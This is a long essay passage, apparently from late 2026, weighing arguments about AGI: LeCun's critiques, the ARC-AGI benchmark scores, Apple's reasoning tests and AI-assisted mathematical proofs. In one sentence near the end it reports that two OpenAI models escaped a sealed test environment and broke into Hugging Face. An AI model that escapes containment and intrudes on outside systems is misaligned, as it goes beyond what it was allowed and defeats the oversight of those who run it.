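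Tool use is now routine and every agent depends on it, which counts against LeCun's case. Results in mathematics count against it even more clearly, including the Navier–Stokes proof that Genewein and colleagues describe. One of his reasons was that a model performs a fixed number of computational steps between input and output. That is true for a single token, but not for a long chain of reasoning. Search tools supply recent information, although the model's parameters still do not change after release. His complaints about factual errors and planning have held up better. Transformer found in July 2026 that leading models were improving at long, multi-step tasks but were often unreliable at them.

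LeCun had made a more specific prediction in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a language model, however powerful, would never learn it. By 2023 chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. The example was poorly chosen, since people often write about furniture and spills. LeCun had supposed that nobody had written the fact down and inferred that a model could not learn it. His mistake matters beyond this example because the data argument makes the same kind of inference on a larger scale.

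His view also informs a financial forecast. In June 2026 he said that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise prices and cut costs, or there would be a "big bubble explosion" (TechSpot, *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*, 2026). He based this mainly on the companies' losses, which they could incur even if their technology works.

In July 2026 LeCun responded to the progress of language models by saying that robots still fall short of a house cat. He had made the same comparison in 2024, when he also pointed out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and a seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere, and V-JEPA 2 failed in three out of four attempts to grasp a box. The comparison with a cat is a good reason to doubt forecasts of AGI that include physical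 work, but it has little bearing on forecasts about software or mathematics, because a cat's abilities don't indicate what is difficult in those fields.

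## The ARC-AGI tests of learning something new

LeCun's comparison with a cat concerns physical ability. The AI researcher François Chollet has long questioned whether language models can learn anything their developers did not prepare them for. He designed the ARC-AGI tests (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), in which people and machines attempt small puzzles that should be new to both. Sceptics took language models' low scores as a sign that the models lacked something essential. In September 2026 a language model scored almost perfectly on the third version, six months after leading models scored below 1%.

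### Skill and intelligence

Chollet distinguishes skill, which is handling familiar problems, from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places. Developers can raise a system's skill with enough data and practice, so a high score on a familiar kind of exam is weak evidence of how well it learns. On this view, AGI is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently.

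A test of intelligence in this sense must prevent stored knowledge from helping. The ARC puzzles therefore rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that a shape has an inside and an outside. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

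In an invented example, the left grid of the first pair has two blue outlines on black, a small closed square and a larger square with a gap in one side. The right grid is identical except that the inside of the closed square is yellow. The rule can't be "fill in every square", because the square with the gap stayed black. "Fill in the smaller outline" fits this pair but not the second, where the closed outline is the larger one and its inside turns yellow. The remaining rule is to colour whatever a complete border encloses. The test grid has a closed L-shape, which appeared in none of the examples, and a big rectangle with one cell missing from its border. The correct answer colours the inside of the L yellow and leaves the inside of the rectangle black. The next puzzle has a different rule, so solving this one hardly helps.

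### Two sets of puzzles, and how models caught up

People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best of 913 teams in a public contest in 2020 solved about 20% with a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years. Even GPT-4.5, which was far larger than its predecessors, scored only about 10%, while people scored above 95%. Chollet inferred that more training on text does not enable models to handle new problems, and in a talk at a 2025 workshop, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he still held that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

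OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, made the breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. The Decoder reports that a specialised version matched human performance. Models without such reasoning still did poorly on the same puzzles in March 2026. These results are good evidence against the claim that scale alone is enough. They are much weaker evidence against language models, because o3 was a language model with more reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time.

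ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes to solve one. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the average person's score as 60%. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Another post there, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, uses the test to argue against rapid progress, saying that a chart of the GPT models' scores would "mostly just be a flat line".

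Top scores soon rose, reaching 40% to 50% by December 2025, according to Knoop in an article that funkervogt quotes in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. The blogger ddxgz writes in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that the second version was "almost saturated" when the third appeared in March 2026.

Chollet did not think the models had become that much better at learning. In the article funkervogt quotes, he believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computation to train models for this one test, which he calls "preemptive brute forcing". A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles like the public ones and practise on them, with a program checking the solutions, until few puzzles are truly new to it.

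The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, matching green with 3 and magenta with 6. The evaluators had given the model grids of digits without naming the test or explaining which digit meant which colour, so this strongly suggests that its training included ARC material. It doesn't show that the model was deliberately trained on millions of imitations, and the foundation allows that the exposure may have been incidental.

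### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 small video games made by ARC Prize's own game studio. Only 25 are public, and the designers made the other 110 harder and deliberately unlike them. They also checked whether any two games were too similar, which was probably the case if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

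Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player has up to five keys, an undo button and a click. The instructions for a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and don't explain the controls or what winning involves. In the game cd82, for instance, one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the player has to recreate a pattern in the top left corner. The player must work all of this out by trial and error, then apply it to later levels that add complications.

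The score depends on the number of actions. If the median person who completed a level took h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the median person scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. The evaluators stop a run at five times the human median, so a completed level normally earns at least 4%. Later levels count for more, with the second weighted twice as heavily as the first, the third three times as heavily, and so on. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason between them for any length of time without lowering its score.

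ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cleared only the first of seven levels in the game ka59. That level has 1/28 of the game's weight, so Opus could score at most 3.6%. It took 37 actions and scored 2.04%, which implies that the median player needed about 28 actions.

When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.50% across the semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays from these two newer models to find out why they did so poorly. Both kept mistaking the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris or Breakout. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the rotating key by its fourth step and seen the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan. In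 another game, ka59, it cleared the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, carried that theory into the second level and never recovered.

ARC Prize paid more than 450 members of the public to play the games in San Francisco, and describes the games as "100% solvable by humans". This means that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that everyone who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 public games, which are the easier ones, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed to complete that level. An AI with a score of 100% would therefore do considerably better than the average person who played.

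### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. Four of those levels are below.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | OpenAI's harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
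| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, every model gets the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. On the cases the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's, presumably because it had to redo less of its reasoning.

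OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score. Many reports compared this with the 7.8% that the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake.

But the headline goes too far the other way. On the forum Hacker News, intenex quotes the launch scorecard as estimating that Sol would score about 30% with OpenAI's harness. If that is right, the model mattered more than the harness, since changing the model adds 55 points in the standard harness and about 70 in OpenAI's, while changing the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra.

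Changing the harness made even more difference to a rival model, Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the standard harness but cleared every level in one that Nvidia built. Clearing a level is easier than clearing it as efficiently as a person, but the result suggests that much of the apparent inability to learn was an inability to keep track.

ARC Prize originally planned to keep harnesses out of its official scores. One reason was an experiment with software that researchers had tuned on three public games. The software raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the software contained much of the intelligence. OpenAI's harness instead uses general features that any developer can call. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, because they remembered their earlier moves. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should solve the games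 in the standard harness, and will now report both scores.

The costs are high in either case. The 99.9% run averaged about $342 a game over the 55 semi-private games. The human players cost about $13 per attempt, or roughly $35 per completed public game after including failed attempts and the $5 bonus for success. People would cost more on the private games, which are harder, but Astra was probably still several times as expensive.

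With OpenAI's harness and maximum effort, however, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The organisers had predicted that AI would continue to need more actions than people, because even a system that solved a game would have to explore much more than a person does. They found instead that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as people.

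Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It reduced each game to a shorthand of objects, rules and planned moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs for combat and the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on screen. These notes and programs are world models in LeCun's sense, since they predict what an action will do. A language model built them while playing games it had not seen before, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't build world models at all.

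### Missing abilities or weak tests

ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. An optimist can read this as a sign that language models acquired the abilities they lacked faster and faster. Chollet partly agrees. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said after Astra's result that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date.

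His foundation had been more doubtful in its April 2026 paper. It said that models could reason well only in domains where they had enough knowledge and where training could supply exact feedback, and that they remained "bound to task-specific training". The private games should have exposed that limit, but Astra played them better than the human players did. The claim could still hold if OpenAI had trained Astra on a huge variety of similar games, which nobody outside the company can rule out. Gary Marcus complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that little was known about how the system works.

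The other reading is that each test measured less than its designers had hoped. ARC Prize gives this reading some support by declining to call Astra AGI. The foundation says it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it describes the games as narrow in format, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The definition also covers any skill a human can acquire, and 135 grid games test only a small sample of those.

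Astra's other results are mixed. It ranked first on an index of more than 50 benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI. But it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. An eightfold rise on ARC-AGI-3 thus came with no rise on a broad test of other work, which is awkward for anyone who regards the games as a measure of general intelligence. Chollet could reply that the Intelligence Index, which covers areas such as knowledge and coding, mostly measures skill, and that a better learner need not start out knowing more.

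Counting moves also leaves out much of efficiency. The foundation lists time, computation, data and risk as resources an intelligent system should save, but uses the number of actions as a proxy for all of them. Astra saved actions by using more computation. A person has also had far less practice with anything like a computer puzzle than a model trained on much of the internet.

Both readings can be true. The early scores did show something models could not do, and the reasoning methods that beat ARC-AGI-1 later made coding agents useful, so the tests measured more than puzzle-solving. But failing such a test is better evidence that a system lacks an ability than passing is that it has one, because a system can pass in a way the designers did not foresee. A score near zero has still been a poor basis for forecasting that an ability is years away, even when the designers had a theory of why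 models lacked it.

### Huang, Marcus and the goalposts

On 6 September, three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI used to train it, and said 400,000 more were coming. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already announced the "AGI era". On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

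Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" in an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Huang plainly had one, but that doesn't make him wrong. The missing definition is the bigger problem. In March, Huang had told Lex Fridman that AGI meant being able to create a billion-dollar company, and declared it achieved. In August, he called the milestone senseless on a call with investors, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. His September post did not mention the billion-dollar company test.

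Investors' reaction was mixed. When markets reopened, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real interest rates would be a better guide than share prices, because they should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. Astra hardly moved them. He also cited a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi in which long-term Treasury yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases. All of this is evidence of what investors expect from AI, and those expectations may be wrong.

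Marcus had responded more warmly to Astra on the day it came out, in a post that he labelled very tentative. He thought the model looked "pretty impressive" and saw its symbolic notes as vindicating his long campaign for AI that manipulates explicit symbols. He thought the important question was how robust the ability would be in open-ended tasks. He suggested trying Astra on ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had managed any of them.

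The research firm Forrester accused critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence, and that Astra meets the lowest of four stages of AGI that the firm defined in August 2025. It concedes, however, that Astra loses whatever it learns in a session when the session ends. Forrester sells reports on the subject, but it is right that hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Knowing when to laugh is a fairer test. Marcus set his criteria almost two years before Astra, so he can't have changed them in response to it, though Huang did change his definition of AGI.

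ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and people a moving target and builds a new test when models pass the old one. Each test can only show that AGI has not arrived. On this approach, AGI would have arrived once nobody could devise another test that ordinary people pass and AI fails. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Few people could pass those, and an AI that failed them might still learn as well as a person does.

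## Mathematics, from failed reasoning tests to solved open problems

Sceptics also drew on mathematics. In two papers, the second from June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that language models failed on school arithmetic and simple puzzles in ways that suggested imitation rather than reasoning. In November 2026, a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in the subject.

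### Apple's tests

GSM8K is a public collection of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Because the problems may have appeared in models' training data, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also tested versions with one or two extra clauses, and others with an added detail that seemed relevant but wasn't. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

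The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models. Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 9B are small models, and the two o1 models were OpenAI's first to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
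| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers lowered the small models' scores but barely changed GPT-4o's. In 2025, Ivanova and colleagues disputed even the small models' drop, objecting that Apple's statistical test treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact, although that score is also based on a sample. With a test that allows for this, they found no significant drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that this result follows from the test's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions because they think someone who understands a question should get every version of it right.

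Irrelevant details lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points, too large a drop to be chance. Several models did no better even after seeing eight worked examples of the same question without the distraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and copy steps from their training data. Their own table gives some reason to doubt this. Two extra clauses more than halved Phi-3-mini's score but left o1-preview's almost unchanged, and o1-preview also handled irrelevant details best. The experiment showed that the models of 2024 were easy to distract, some much more than others. It included no human test-takers, so it doesn't show how far schoolchildren would have fallen for the same tricks.

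*GSM-Symbolic* also forecast that more training data would not improve reasoning. The researchers based this forecast on a small model they trained on 10,000 questions with one extra clause. It became slightly better at such questions but worse at those with two extra clauses.

Apple's next paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested models that write out long chains of working on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks (31 moves) but almost always failed with eight (255 moves). As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the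 model began to write less working, although it had used only part of its 64,000-token allowance. The models did no better when the prompt spelled out the method for them to follow. Shojaee and colleagues thought that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, soon followed. It calculated that at ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens have room for only 12 or 13 disks, and it quoted a model that stopped early "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen admits that the collapse came well before that limit. Shojaee and colleagues answered that with eight disks the first wrong move came at about move 40, which was an error rather than a decision to stop. They also ruled out bad luck in the choice of tokens, because DeepSeek's R1 model collapsed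 at eight disks when they made it always pick its most probable token, one disk earlier than with random choice.

Lawsen had more success asking for a short program that solves the puzzle. In a small number of trials, several models could write one that works for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues point out that such programs are standard and probably occur in the training data. A model may therefore have recalled the method without being able to carry out a long series of steps itself. Neither result is strong evidence about whether a model can work out something new.

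Lawsen's other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, was right. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the researchers had counted failures on these versions against the models. They later dropped those cases and argued that the finding stood, because models already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

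Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In River Crossing, it had little trouble with three pairs in a two-seat boat, the case on which Apple's defence relied, and it solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat had four seats. It struggled only with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. The River Crossing failures Apple reported therefore mostly reflected impossible puzzles and the models Apple had chosen. In the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini still failed at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so output limits were not the whole explanation for failures on that puzzle.

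### From Olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, a month after *The Illusion of Thinking* appeared, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Each solved five of the six problems. The problems were new, but the organisers already had solutions to them.

Open problems were harder. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes and revises programs while other software scores the results. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said that a specialist might have obtained any one of these results with some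 months of work.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026) describes this in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* as the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. The Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when systems of polynomials can be reversed, followed in July.

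The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in stages. It concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians define by extending the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex values of s. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. If no zero has a real part above θ, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is off by at most roughly x^θ, and the lowest possible θ is 1/2.

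In August a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how the model raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

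In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Only one of the seven had been solved before. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, rumours had circulated among mathematicians about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result.

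On 6 October OpenAI posted hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company tried the model on about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of these as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computation for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result actually cost about 11 times as much, which is still cheap for research mathematics.

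One of the October results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which puts θ below 1 by some fixed margin. The mathematician Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of it as "complete science fiction". Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found the proof on 18 October and had a computer-checked version the next day. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

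On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Few people had expected it so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

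djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. How often people mention a problem is a measure of attention rather than depth. But mathematicians had chosen these problems long before any AI system could solve them, so nobody can say that a developer picked them to suit its model.

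### What changed

Part of the change came from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which Shojaee and colleagues credit with the reasoning gains of DeepSeek's R1. They also question what it adds, because on one mathematics benchmark ordinary models came close to reasoning models when they could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts and needed only one to be right. On that benchmark, the training seems mostly to have made the models better at finding answers they could already produce with enough attempts. The gap was wider on two harder exams, but the researchers could not tell whether those exams demanded better reasoning or had leaked less into the training data.

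Developers also spend much more computation on each problem. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took 1 to 20 million tokens, about 15 to 300 times the limit in Apple's puzzle experiments.

Checking then yields a reliable result from many unreliable attempts. In Lean, a mathematician or a model writes both the theorem and the proof as code. For instance, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and shows that their sum is 2(a + b). Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results. A developer can use the result of this check as a reward in training, and an agent can use it to find and repair the faulty step in a long argument. In May 2026 George Tsoukalas and colleagues described an agent of this kind that solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some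 math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

### Is mathematics a special case?

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a program can check whether an answer is right. Models can then practise easily, and their mistakes do little harm. OpenAI's model produced something worth reporting for about one problem in 11, which is useful because someone can discard the rest. A company that received 4,000 business plans, 372 of them good, would have no such way to find the good ones.

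The October batch supports this reply only in part. Just 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, so for the others OpenAI must have relied on a less exact judgement of which arguments were valid. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. Few people can have read most of the manuscripts by then, so more errors may have been found since. But the low early count suggests that the models had learned to produce good arguments without a program to check each step. It remains uncertain whether they can do so in law or medicine, where even experts disagree about what a good argument is.

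Even in mathematics, checking a proof in Lean is not enough. Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one people care about. If the translation leaves out a condition, a flawless proof may establish something trivial. This risk is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which is fairly short to state, but greater for hundreds of specialised results. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the October statements matched the original problems.

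A checker cannot determine whether a theorem is interesting, or explain it. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to turn his proof into ordinary mathematical prose, he ended up with more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

### Solving problems and posing them

Besides answering questions, mathematicians decide which ones to ask and invent concepts that make old questions easy. People posed all the problems in this record, most of them decades earlier, and no result so far amounts to a new theory proposed by a machine. This gap is real, but it is partly a lack of evidence, because the companies mainly asked their models to solve existing problems. Few mathematicians create a new theory either, so requiring one is a high standard for general intelligence.

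A cruder version of this reply, that AI mostly finds counterexamples, doesn't fit the data. Counterexamples may take little insight to find, since a single number can refute a claim about all numbers and a long search may turn one up. But among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 of 372, in the October batch. Most of the results were general proofs.

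The proofs also seem to contain ideas, although many came from people. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, says his favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant field. He found it in two of OpenAI's solutions to almost unrelated problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". One could describe this as recombining known techniques, as Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus did earlier in the year, but Sauer says mathematicians work in much the same way, applying a few tricks again and again.

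The Riemann proof would be a better test of originality. Tao said in March that people prize the problem because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a connection between fields that nobody had linked. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains either. Experts have already unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof, and one of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

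If people can't follow the proofs, they can't easily build on them. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI far surpasses people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. He offers this as a story to learn from and expects mathematicians to adapt. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that practical uses would follow if mathematicians understood the ideas in them. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. AI would then have to do the work that, according to this reply, it can't do.

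### Marcus's hybrid reading

Gary Marcus gives the credit to hybrid, or "neurosymbolic", systems, which combine a neural network with software that manipulates explicit symbols. He interpreted GPT-6 Astra's notes in the ARC games the same way. Several of the mathematical results fit his description. AlphaEvolve pairs a language model with a program that scores its work, Tsoukalas and colleagues pair a language model with Lean, and the Riemann proof exists only as Lean code.

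The Olympiad results fit less well. In 2024, Google DeepMind earned a silver-medal score with systems that worked largely in Lean and other symbolic software. A year later, gold-level models from DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their proofs in ordinary language without such tools. Most of the October results also lacked a complete Lean proof, although OpenAI may have used other software.

In the work that used Lean, the language model contributed far more than Lean did. Lean rejects bad steps but doesn't suggest good ones, and there are far too many possible proofs to try them all. Lean has existed since 2013 and had proved no famous open problem by itself. The new part was a language model good enough to propose steps worth checking.

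Marcus is right that next-word prediction alone didn't produce these successes. But a language model that calls a proof checker is an agent with a tool, which optimists have always counted among the ordinary improvements to present methods. His reading is also hard to reconcile with the Apple papers, which sceptics had welcomed. Shojaee and colleagues barred tools from their puzzles because they wanted to measure reasoning, and compared a model with software to a student who lets a computer do the integration in an exam. The Tower of Hanoi failures are therefore little evidence of what a model with tools can achieve, and if using tools counts as reasoning, Apple tested only part of the system.

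### What is left of the claim about scale

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal. A Lean-checked proof of an open problem meets that definition about as well as anything could, since a program has confirmed every step and nobody had reached the goal before. Even if the model only matches patterns inside, pattern-matching has then achieved what people thought only reasoning could, and that label no longer helps anyone predict where models will fail. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of sceptics who respond to each result by saying that nobody had ever doubted it, and then name a new feat that would change their minds.

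The claim that more next-word training alone would never yield reasoning has held up better. Apple's doubts about training data came from an experiment in which a small model studied worked examples. The models behind the later results improved instead by practising on problems with checkable answers and using far more computation on each question. The sceptics were wrong to assume that a limit of one training method applied to language models in general.

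Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Apple's kiwi question, which tested whether a model could tell which details of a messy request matter, gives a reason to take this seriously. An open problem in mathematics comes with the irrelevant details already removed, so the results of 2026 provide little evidence about that skill.

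## New learning methods, and whether needing one would make AGI distant

A language model that proves a theorem is no better at mathematics afterwards unless its developer trains it again, because its weights (parameters) stay fixed after release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter (2026) point out in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that the intrusion did not change the weights, so the models learned nothing from it. A person in a new job learns all the time, and from far fewer examples than a model needs. This difference in learning is the strongest remaining technical objection to language models as a path to AGI. Some people also conclude from it that AGI must be far off, which is a separate claim.

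### What a frozen model cannot do

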